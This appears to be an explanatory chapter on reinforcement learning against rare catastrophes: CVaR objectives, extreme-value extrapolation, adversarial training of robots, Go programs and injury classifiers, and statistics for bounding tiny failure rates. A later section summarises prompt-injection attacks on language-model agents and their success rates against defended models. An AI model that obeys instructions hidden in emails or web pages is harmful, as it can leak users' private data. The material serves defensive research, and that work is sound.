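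In general, the crashes lower CVaR by about $pL/\alpha$. At the smaller stake and with $\alpha=0.05$, that is 2 points, compared with 0.1 for average reward. Driving slower all winter loses only 0.2 points per trip, so it is now clearly worthwhile. Any tail narrower than the worst half of trips would make this precaution worthwhile.

But a narrower tail does not produce more crashes. The table shows what different tails contain at the smaller stake, and how many trips the agent has to make on average to collect 100 from each.

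| Tail | Crashes as a share of the tail | CVaR | Trips needed for 100 tail trips | Average number of crashes among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Worst 5% | 1 in 5,000 | about 77 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 in 100 | about −33 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Worst 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2 | about −4,900 | 5 million | 50 |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | all | −9,900 | 10 million | 100 |

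The crashes dominate the tail only if the developers choose a fraction close to the frequency of the bridge, and estimating the objective then takes millions of trips.

Ray and colleagues argue against applying such a risk measure to a single reward, because this mixes safety with performance. An agent trained on the worst 5% of trips works mostly on avoiding traffic jams and wrong turns. Developers can prevent this by limiting the CVaR of a separate safety cost, but estimating it takes just as many trips.

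### How CVaR training overlooks good strategies

The standard CVaR policy gradient makes poor use of its data. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this estimate from a batch of $N$ episodes:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,G_i\le\hat q_\alpha}\big(G_i-\hat q_\alpha\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

The sum includes only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the batch. Since $\alpha$ is often between 1% and 5%, the method discards 95% to 99% of the episodes. The factor $G_i-\hat q_\alpha$ is never positive, so the update can discourage bad actions but never directly reinforces good ones.

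This can stop learning altogether, which the researchers call *blindness to success*. In their demonstration maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the higher average return, but the long path does better in the worst 5% of episodes. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them. In most batches, the worst episodes were ones where the agent reached neither the guard nor the target, and all of them returned −32. The factor $G_i-\hat q_\alpha$ was therefore zero for each of them, which made the gradient zero.

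Larger batches don't help. Suppose a fraction $\beta$ of episodes share the same worst return, and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

For $\alpha=5\%$, $\beta=25\%$ and batches of 400 episodes, it is below 1 in 10 million even after a million updates.

The driving agent could get stuck the same way if its developers made the tail too narrow. Suppose they train on the worst 1 in 200,000 trips, the agent crashes on 90% of icy bridges, and every crash returns exactly −9,900. Crashes then occur in 1.8 of every 200,000 trips, so they fill the whole tail, and the exact gradient is zero because every return in the tail is the same. The agent crosses the other 10% safely, but those crossings never enter an update because they fall outside the tail.

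### Separating the conditions from the strategy

An episode can go badly because its conditions were hard or because the agent acted badly. Greenberg and colleagues want the agent to train in hard conditions but still learn from whatever works there. Their method, CeSoR, separates the two by repeating these steps:

1. Draw 20% of the batch from the natural distribution of conditions and the rest from an adjustable one.
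2. Run the policy in all of them and find which conditions led to the worst returns.
3. Shift the adjustable distribution towards those conditions.
4. Update the policy on the worst fraction $\alpha'$ of episodes, using importance weights to correct for the shifted conditions.

The fraction $\alpha'$ starts at 1, so the agent learns from successes as well as failures early in training. It falls steadily to the target $\alpha$ over the first 80% of training. The episodes from the natural distribution keep exposing the agent to all kinds of conditions, in case different ones become dangerous as it improves. If the sampler could draw exactly from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, it would cut the variance of the gradient estimate to at most $\alpha$ times its original value, which would make up for the discarded data.

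In the maze, CeSoR learned the long path, but each of its two parts failed when used alone. With only the shifted conditions, the algorithm still did not learn from successful episodes. With only the gradual narrowing of the tail, the agent learned the short path.

In the second test, the agent had to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds without colliding, and the target was the worst 1% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other methods. The CeSoR agent kept a greater distance and avoided the rare accidents that the agent trained on average return had. Standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training even when judged by CVaR.

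In the third test, agents assigned computer servers to user requests, which occasionally surged. The agent trained with CeSoR normally used five servers and added more during a surge. The agent from ordinary training used four and responded slowly at peak times, while the one from standard CVaR training kept eight running all the time. So an agent trained with CeSoR can prepare for bad conditions without being overcautious in good ones.

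These rare events were much more common than the icy bridge. The leading driver braked hard with a probability of 0.002 at each of 20 decisions, so this happened in about 4% of episodes, or about 16 times in a natural batch of 400. An event as rare as the icy bridge would occur about twice in that experiment's 500 updates if all the conditions came from the natural distribution. The sampler can't shift towards a condition until it has drawn that condition at least once.

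CeSoR also clips its importance weights to between 1/5 and 5 to keep the updates stable. If it raised the icy bridge to half of all trips, the correct weight for a bridge trip would be 0.00002. Clipping would raise that weight to 1/5, so each bridge trip would count 10,000 times as much as it should, and the oversampling would go largely uncorrected.

### Extrapolating from bad outcomes to worse ones

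If the developers can't control the conditions, they can use moderately bad outcomes to estimate how bad the extreme ones are. One way to do this is with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large values. In safe reinforcement learning, the theory provides a training objective, though it can also help forecast failures after deployment.

The method chooses a high threshold $u$ and looks at the amounts $Y$ by which losses exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

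$$P(Y\le y)\approx1-\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how large the excesses typically are, and the shape $\xi$ describes how slowly the probability of even larger ones falls off. After fitting both numbers, the developers can calculate the average loss in a much smaller tail:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right),\qquad s=\frac{P(X>u)}{\alpha}$$

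Here $X$ is the loss, so a higher CVaR is worse, and $s$ measures how far the formula extrapolates beyond the threshold. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $u+\sigma(1+\ln s)$.

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use this estimate to train a policy. In their controlled test, the objective was the worst 0.2% of outcomes. Each batch had 2,000 episodes, so an ordinary estimate would use only four of them. Their algorithm tries thresholds between the 79th and 98th percentiles, so it fits the curve to between 40 and 420 episodes. It then changes each policy parameter slightly, simulates new episodes with the same random numbers, and measures how the estimated CVaR changes.

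This gave lower errors than the ordinary estimate, especially when the losses had a heavy tail. But the test favoured the method because the simulated losses followed the assumed distribution exactly. The researchers then applied it to *hedging*, in which a bank that has sold an option buys other assets to offset its possible losses. The policy's one parameter was the fraction of a certain risk to offset, and the aim was to reduce the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases. The method again came closer to the best value than the ordinary estimate did, and its advantage was larger with 1,000 simulated price histories than with 10,000. Neither method settled on the exact optimum.

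The algorithm needs separate simulations for each parameter, so it suits only small policies. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, remove this limit by differentiating the CVaR formula directly, which gives the gradient for all of a neural network's weights at once. They trained two otherwise identical networks to hedge an option against the worst 0.1% of losses, one with the ordinary CVaR estimate and one with the extrapolated estimate.

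On 100,000 ordinary price histories, the two performed almost identically. On 3,000 histories from the 0.1% of cases in which the option paid out most, using the extrapolated estimate instead of the ordinary one lowered the mean loss from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest loss from 114.27 to 84.36. The advantage appeared with training sets of every size from 50,000 to 400,000 histories.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that this result doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In an earlier experiment, both kinds of training eventually reached a similar CVaR on validation data, although training with the extrapolated estimate got there faster. The 3,000 test cases were those with the largest payouts, which may not be the ones where each network lost most. Large price jumps were also fairly common, occurring in about 2.5% of histories, so even the smallest training set contained more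 than 1,000 of them.

Both methods depend on assumptions about the tail. The formula requires $\xi<1$, since otherwise the average loss is infinite, and the neural-network version requires $\xi<1/2$ so that the variance is finite too. The proof that this version's estimate approaches the true CVaR assumes that the excesses follow the Pareto curve exactly. The algorithm tests the curve's fit, but Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out that passing the test doesn't prove the assumption. If no threshold passes, the algorithm uses the ordinary estimate, which relies on few observations. The losses must also change smoothly with the network's weights, which is true of trading losses but not of a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a car crashes.

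The main assumption is that extreme losses continue the pattern of moderate ones. In the driving example, the worst 5% of ordinary trips fall at least 16.4 points below the average, and by 4.2 points more than that on average. Extrapolating to the worst 1 in 100,000 trips with $\xi=0$ gives

$$16.4+4.2\,(1+\ln5{,}000)\approx56$$

points below average, or a return of about 44. The actual return in a crash is −9,900 at the smaller stake and −99,999,900 at the larger. Traffic jams and wrong turns contain no information about ice. A threshold high enough to exclude them would leave only crashes, and the agent would again need 100,000 trips for each one. Extrapolation is therefore more useful when severe and moderate losses have the same cause, as with large and small price movements.

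### Averages also hide rare successes

The same problem arises when the rare event is a good one. In Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (TailRL), Bagnell and colleagues replace expected reward with an objective that gives rare successes more weight. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of exceeding reward level $\tau$, the two objectives are

$$J_{\text{expected}}=\int_0^1 p(\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad J_{\text{TailRL}}=\int_0^1\log p(\tau)\,d\tau$$

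The logarithm multiplies the gradient for each reward level by $1/p(\tau)$, so a level that the agent exceeds once in 100 attempts gets 100 times the weight it has in the expected reward.

The experiments used mazes written as text, starting from models that found a shortest path in between 0.01% and 1% of attempts. Models that began with frequent successes learned well with either expected reward or TailRL. When successes were very rare, training on expected reward did not reliably improve the models, but TailRL still worked.

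In another test, a small language model had to make computer programs run faster. The reward was the speedup, or zero if the program was incorrect. Before training, 23.5% of the model's answers were correct but no faster than the original, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, which train on expected reward, the model learned to copy the original program. More than 98% of its answers were then correct, but the mean reward was just below 1. With TailRL, the mean reward reached 2.92, and the best of 1,024 answers ran on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO. GRPO and RLOO did worse even on mean reward, which they are designed to maximize, because the model settled on copying before it had learned from the rare faster programs.

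TailRL also reduced the share of the model's single answers that were correct. This is acceptable when a tester can discard the failures, but not when every answer takes effect.

Nor would TailRL help the driving agent cross the bridge. The probability of exceeding any reward level between a crash and an ordinary trip is 0.99999, so the weight is almost exactly 1. Developers would need a mirror-image objective that weights bad outcomes by the inverse of their frequency, which in theory would multiply the effect of a crash by 100,000. But TailRL estimates its weights from a group of $N$ attempts, and the multiplier it achieves on average is

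$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

which can't exceed $N$. With groups of 16, a mirror-image version would multiply the effect of a crash by at most 16.

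## Adversarial training: searching for the cases that chance does not supply

CVaR and similar objectives give a crash more weight, but the agent still has to crash before it can learn from the crash. In *adversarial training*, an adversary searches for situations in which the agent fails, and the agent trains on those situations. The adversary can be a person, a search algorithm or a second neural network. An icy bridge comes up by chance once in 100,000 trips on average, but an adversary that controls the route and the weather in a simulator can produce one on every trip.

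### The adversary's choice replaces natural frequency

Let $x$ be a situation, $p(x)$ its natural probability and $\ell(\pi,x)$ the average loss of policy $\pi$ in that situation. Ordinary training solves the problem on the left, and adversarial training solves the one on the right:

$$\min_\pi\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(\pi,x)\qquad\qquad\min_\pi\,\max_{x\in X}\,\ell(\pi,x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of situations the adversary can choose. The maximum selects the situation where the policy does worst, and the minimum selects the policy whose worst situation is least bad. Natural probability appears only on the left. At the smaller stake, if an agent crashes on 99.9% of icy bridges, the ordinary objective gives it a pull of about 0.0001 towards gentle braking. If the adversary puts the agent on an icy bridge every time, the pull is about 10.

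CVaR, the average loss over the worst 5% of trips, corresponds to a weaker adversary. This adversary can change how often each situation occurs, but can't make any situation more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as it naturally is. If $x$ describes everything in an episode that depends on chance, the highest average loss the adversary can cause is exactly the CVaR of the loss at level $\alpha$. With $\alpha=5\%$, the adversary can make the icy bridge occur up to 20 times as often, or on 1 trip in 5,000, while an adversary without a cap can make it occur on every trip.

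An unrestricted adversary can also leave the agent bad at ordinary driving. While the agent gets merging wrong half the time, it loses an average of 2.5 points per merge. The adversary keeps choosing the bridge until the average loss there is smaller than that, which at the smaller stake means the agent crashes on fewer than 1 in 4,000 crossings. Until then, the agent gets no practice at merging. If some bridge is impossible to cross, the adversary chooses it forever. Developers therefore usually mix the adversary's situations with ordinary ones.

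### One round of training

For the driving agent, a round might go as follows:

1. The developers freeze the policy, and the adversary proposes trips by setting the route, weather and traffic.
2. The agent drives these trips in a simulator. The adversary's score is the agent's loss, so an adversary that learns shifts towards trips that go badly.
3. The simulator, a person or another model checks that each apparent failure is real.
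4. The developers freeze the adversary and train the agent on the failures, along with ordinary trips.
5. The adversary starts searching again, this time against the updated policy.

The first round might find the icy bridge, and the second might find an icy bridge in a crosswind. If the developers stop after the fourth step and test the agent only on the failures they have already found, they learn whether the repair worked but not what other failures remain.

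### Pushing simulated robots off balance

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) presented an early version for reinforcement learning in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted policies that would still work despite differences between a simulator and the real world, such as a floor with less friction. Listing every possible difference is impractical, so they modeled the differences as extra forces on the robot and trained an adversary to apply the most damaging ones. At each step, the adversary receives the negative of the robot's reward. The algorithm trains the robot for some iterations with the adversary frozen, then the adversary with the robot frozen, and repeats.

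The researchers limited how hard the adversary could push. This limit has the same role as $\alpha$ in CVaR, because a stronger adversary makes the robot train on worse outcomes. If the adversary is too strong, learning becomes unstable or the task becomes impossible.

Fifty policies were trained for each of five simulated tasks. The table gives the average return of the best policy when nothing disturbs the robot.

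| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Running on two legs (half-cheetah) | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimming | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopping on one leg | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walking on two legs | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Adversarial training therefore caused little or no loss of performance in ordinary conditions. When Pinto and colleagues trained a new adversary against each finished policy, the adversarially trained robots performed better than the conventionally trained ones. They also coped better with changes in body mass and friction that were absent from training, where the adversary had only pushed them. This is encouraging for handling dangers that nobody has modelled, provided they act on the robot much as a push does. But the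 tests measured average return under altered conditions, so they don't show how often a robot would fail in very rare conditions.

### A classifier that must not miss an injury

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) targeted rare failures in settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, and where people can recognise a catastrophe during training but can't check every output after deployment. As a harmless stand-in, they used a story-writing task in which a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and adds one more, which must not introduce any physical injury to a character. A second network, the classifier, estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury, and the system discards sentences that score too high. In this task, a catastrophic failure is an injury that the classifier lets through.

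The first classifier trained on 166,210 passages that contractors had labelled. Three rounds of attack followed, each adding a new kind of example:

- Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as less than 5% likely to contain one. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. With their labels, these supplied 12,514 examples.
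- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and listed replacements that would lower it. This produced 4,904 examples.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, removing enough of the original passages to keep the total the same. They set the filter to discard any sentence that the classifier scored as more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. This strict threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but human raters still found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones.

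The researchers then measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure and how many injuries each classifier missed in 100,033 passages that nobody had written to fool it.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

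Finding failures became about twice as hard, and the remaining failures seemed less blatant, though only one researcher judged this, by rating ten passages per classifier. Passages that fooled the final classifier mostly fooled the earlier ones too, so most of its weaknesses were left over from earlier classifiers rather than created by adversarial training.

The number of misses in ordinary passages did not change. Ziegler and colleagues take this to mean that adversarial training did no harm there, and note that random testing is a very inefficient way to compare classifiers this reliable. The result provides no evidence of a benefit either. If training had halved the expected number of misses from two to one, a test of this size would still find two or more about a quarter of the time.

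The researchers do not claim to have made the system reliable. Contractors tended to write borderline injuries, while the researchers, using the same tool, found more blatant ones that the classifier also missed. They call for stronger and more varied attacks and better ways to measure reliability. A classifier trained on thousands of contractors' passages may also learn to recognise the contractors' habits, which would slow the contractors down without making the classifier better at detecting injuries in general.

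### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The adversary played poorly enough that amateurs could defeat it, but it beat KataGo with a *cyclic attack*, in which KataGo builds a ring of connected stones and fails to detect that they are about to be captured. KataGo had this weakness even though robustness seems easier to achieve in Go, where the best programs play far better than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and resisting an opponent is already the point of the game.

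KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it practised the positions that its own style of play led to. Similarly, a skilled driver rarely skids and so gets little practice at handling skids. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests this feedback loop as a likely cause of the weakness, and tests three defences by training new opponents against each defended program.

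KataGo's developer had already tried one of them. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, started from hand-made cyclic positions. The program then defended well against the original adversary. But a new opponent, trained with 6% as much computation as the program, beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games through a trick, unrelated to the cyclic attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones. Another opponent used a new form of the cyclic attack. The developer added positions from both to the training data, but a third new opponent, also using a cyclic attack, beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games.

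For the next defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. It soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer.

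The table shows how often new opponents won. A program is stronger when it searches more positions before each move, and KataGo is superhuman when it searches 64.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
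| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The opponent that won 81% of games was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. It won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions, so the nine rounds did make attacks harder. But nearly all the successful opponents still used cyclic attacks, in variations that a human would handle as easily as the original. The program had learned to defend against particular shapes but not against cyclic attacks in general.

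Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they think training on enough different attacks might eventually produce a robust program. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as repairing the program.

### Language models that read untrusted text

Adversarial training is now a routine part of building language-model agents, because people do attack these agents. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document, hoping an agent will read and obey them. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), companies and academic researchers commonly run an automated attacker against a model and then train the model on the attacks that work.

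Google DeepMind used adversarial training while developing Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a set of attacks that worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked only 18% of the time on the new model. The researchers then reran their search methods directly against Gemini 2.5. The most successful method got the model to leak private information in 53.6% of tests in an email scenario and 94.6% in a calendar scenario, compared with nearly 100% in both for Gemini 2.0. The adversarial training had included the email tool but not the calendar. Shi and colleagues say that without the new search they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

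They call adversarial training necessary but not sufficient. It did no noticeable damage to the model's general abilities, and it worked well with another defence, an explicit warning in the model's instructions. Adding the warning reduced the 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning without adversarial training had left Gemini 2.0 at 10.8%.

Later methods have done better against attackers that adapt. In *SecPO* (2026), the strongest of three adaptive attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time against an adversarially trained model, compared with 94.0% against an earlier defended model. The adversarially trained model had seen less sophisticated attacks in training than in the test, so the defence had generalised to some extent.

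Training on more attacks does not always give a model a better defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment from the *PIPETTE* project with two automated attackers. One succeeded in 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded in 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each collection and tested both copies with attacks that neither copy had seen. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The test was small, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons. The researchers' explanation is that an attacker that finds a working trick keeps rewording it, so thousands of examples may cover only a few weaknesses.

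### What a failed search can show

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it could have found the failures that exist. Suppose an adversary picks at random from ten kinds of weather, including ice, and 1 route in 100 crosses a bridge. If the agent fails only on icy bridges, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the problem, and a search of 10,000 attempts would miss it about once in 22,000 searches. If the adversary's list has rain, fog and wind but no ice, no number of attempts will expose the problem. A safe agent would show no failures in 10,000 attempts with either list, so readers need to know what was on the list to judge how much that result means.

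Like the agents it attacks, a learning adversary can't learn from outcomes that never occur in its training. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) observes that an attacker gets no learning signal when every attempt against a strong model fails. When an adversary stops improving, the agent may be robust or the adversary may be stuck. In the Go experiments, three of the intermediate programs looked unusually hard to beat until the researchers found that the final adversary could beat them all. *Climbing the Hill* trains its attacker on a sequence of increasingly robust models, much as Uesato and colleagues trained their failure predictor on weaker agents. It finds that leading models and defences are still vulnerable.

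Adversarial training repairs failures that a search can find, but the evidence from Go and Gemini shows that a harder or newer search often finds others. Critics conclude that passing an adversarial test is little evidence of safety, and this is the main dispute about the method. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concedes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. But the company keeps repeating the cycle of attack and repair because each repair makes attacks harder, and because access to the model's private reasoning gives its own attacker an advantage over outsiders.

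The objection is weaker for natural dangers than for deliberate attacks. In Go, a new opponent can always look for weaknesses in the finished defence, but the weather does not adapt to a driving agent. If developers discover that the agent fails on the icy bridge and correct this, the correction lasts unless the agent forgets it, even if an adversary could still defeat the agent in some contrived way. Coverage is still a problem, because the search may never have tried the natural situation that matters.

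### Three ways to widen the reach

More varied adversaries should leave fewer gaps. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) replaces Pinto and colleagues' single adversary with a population of them. *PIPETTE* gives its attacker an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique. Zorz reports that afterwards, standard attacks succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average, while attackers that adapted over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 test tasks. Automated attackers can also find more failures than human testers. OpenAI's attack model GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios and human testers in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

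Another approach trains attacker and defender together, so that each learns against the other's current version. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove that if this game reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender answers every adversarial prompt safely. But it is hard to check whether the game has reached equilibrium, because an attacker that has stopped improving may only be stuck.

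*Training on internal representations.* A search through inputs has to construct an actual icy bridge. *Latent adversarial training* disturbs the network's internal signals instead. If $h$ stands for the early layers and $g$ for the later ones, it solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\,\ell\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is an ordinary input, $y$ is the correct response and $\delta$ is the disturbance, whose size cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. As *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains, this can expose a weakness without an input that triggers it. On a wet road, for example, the adversary might find the internal pattern that makes the driving agent brake hard. Training the agent to brake gently anyway could then help on ice, if ice produces a similar pattern.

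*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that latent adversarial training made image and language models more robust to new kinds of attack and to hidden triggers, even though the training data contained no examples of either. It also found cases where training for robustness made models more vulnerable to failures nobody had anticipated. The search may use disturbances that no input could produce, and it may miss real dangers whose patterns fall outside the permitted range. Finding these problems takes a new attack on the trained model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this by training a new attacker against each defended model.

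*Searching for realistic cases only.* An unrestricted adversary may search situations that will never occur. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that simple rewording still defeats trained models because existing methods cover the range of likely prompts poorly. The paper's method uses a second language model to generate varied prompts that are probable in ordinary text, and combines these with adversarial disturbances. The resulting models were substantially more robust than those from earlier methods.

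*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2026) limits the adversary differently. The adversary can give more weight to hard examples, but the reweighted data must stay within a fixed statistical distance of the original data. Even a tight limit lets it make rare cases much more common. If the distance is relative entropy and the limit is 0.1, an adversary that concentrates on the icy bridge can raise its frequency from 1 in 100,000 trips to about 1 in 64, provided the data already includes such trips.

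Limiting the adversary to realistic situations works better than including realism in its score. Suppose the adversary maximises probability times loss. At the smaller stake, the bridge scores 0.1 if the agent always crashes there, and merging scores 0.25 if the agent gets it wrong half the time. The adversary would choose merging until the error rate fell to 20%, so training would again prioritise situations by their share of expected loss, which adversarial training was meant to avoid. If the adversary instead maximises loss alone among situations more common than 1 in a million, it can still choose the bridge, whatever the bridge's exact frequency above that cutoff.

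### Adversarial failure rates and natural ones

An adversarial failure rate depends on both the agent and the adversary. Ziegler and colleagues' tool accepted a passage only if it fooled the classifier under attack, so the classifier's miss rate on those passages was 100% by construction. The same classifier missed about 2 injuries per 100,000 ordinary passages. Similarly, *PIPETTE* uses 40 test tasks chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so a 10% attack success rate there does not mean that one email in ten would hijack the agent.

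Failure rates under an adversary and in natural use can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose one driving agent crashes on every icy bridge and nowhere else, while another crashes on 1 trip in 1,000, whatever the conditions. An adversary that puts an icy bridge on every trip makes the first agent crash every time, while the second still crashes on only 1 trip in 1,000. In natural use, if 1 trip in 100,000 crosses an icy bridge, the second agent crashes 100 times as often as the first.

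Converting between the failure rate under search and the natural failure rate requires importance weights, which are calculated from each situation's natural probability and the probability that the search would choose it. A simulator may supply both probabilities for weather and routes. But nobody knows the natural probability of a particular malicious email, and that probability changes because attackers send more of whatever works.

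## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

An adversarial search can show that a policy fails somewhere, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. The direct way to measure its failure rate is to run the policy under ordinary conditions and count the failures. If the policy rarely fails, the count will usually be zero, and how strongly that supports a low failure rate depends on how many episodes were run.

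### What a clean record proves

Let $q$ be the failure probability of one episode. If episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}$$

If the true failure probability were $3/n$ or higher, $n$ episodes would produce no failures at most about 5% of the time. Developers who see no failures in $n$ episodes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about $3/n$.

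If a driving agent crashes on every icy bridge, and 1 trip in 100,000 crosses one, it takes about 300,000 trips without a crash to rule out that failure rate. A test of 10,000 trips without a crash shows only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, a limit 30 times higher than this agent's true rate.

To pass such a test reliably, an agent has to be much safer than the bound. An agent that crashes once in a million trips has a 26% chance of crashing at least once in 300,000 trips. To pass 95% of the time, an agent must crash no more than about once in 6 million trips. If one crash occurs, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the developers need about 474,000 trips in total to reach the same conclusion.

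The bound limits how often the agent fails, not how much reward each failure loses. After 300,000 clean trips, crashes at the larger stake could still lower the average by up to 1,000 points per trip. To show that they lower it by less than 1 point, the developers would need 300 million clean trips.

The calculation assumes that the test trips are independent, that they come from the same distribution as trips after deployment, and that the policy stays fixed. If a simulator replays 3,000 recorded trips 100 times each with almost no variation, the developers have 300,000 clean trips but only about 3,000 independent ones, so the bound is 1 in 1,000. If all the trips took place in July, the bound doesn't apply to January. The same agent would crash ten times as often in a region with ten times as many icy bridges.

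Retraining breaks the third assumption. Each update creates a new policy, which may be less reliable than the last, so the count of clean trips starts again from zero. Uesato and colleagues found that the reliability of their humanoid agent went up and down from one checkpoint to the next. If the agent crashes on trip 200,000 and the developers retrain it to fix the fault, the earlier trips provide little evidence about what else the update changed.

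A pass is also weaker evidence if the developers tested many versions. An agent that crashes on every icy bridge has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trips without a crash. If the developers test 20 such agents, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

### Road miles and flight software

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

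Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the corresponding test for injuries needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone. Their calculation also leaves out the many software updates that would occur during a 12.5-year test.

Engineers faced this problem earlier with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. One computer would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure to show that it meets this limit, according to the zero-failure formula.

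If a system fails only when two separately written programs both fail, multiplying their failure rates gives the system's rate only if their failures are independent. For programs that each fail in 1 one-hour run out of 30,000, that rate would be about 1 run out of 900 million. But programmers often make mistakes on the same hard cases, and Butler and Finelli argued that verifying independence would take as much testing as measuring the joint rate directly.

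Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for time $t$ without a failure survives a further time $t'$ with probability

$$\frac{t}{t+t'}$$

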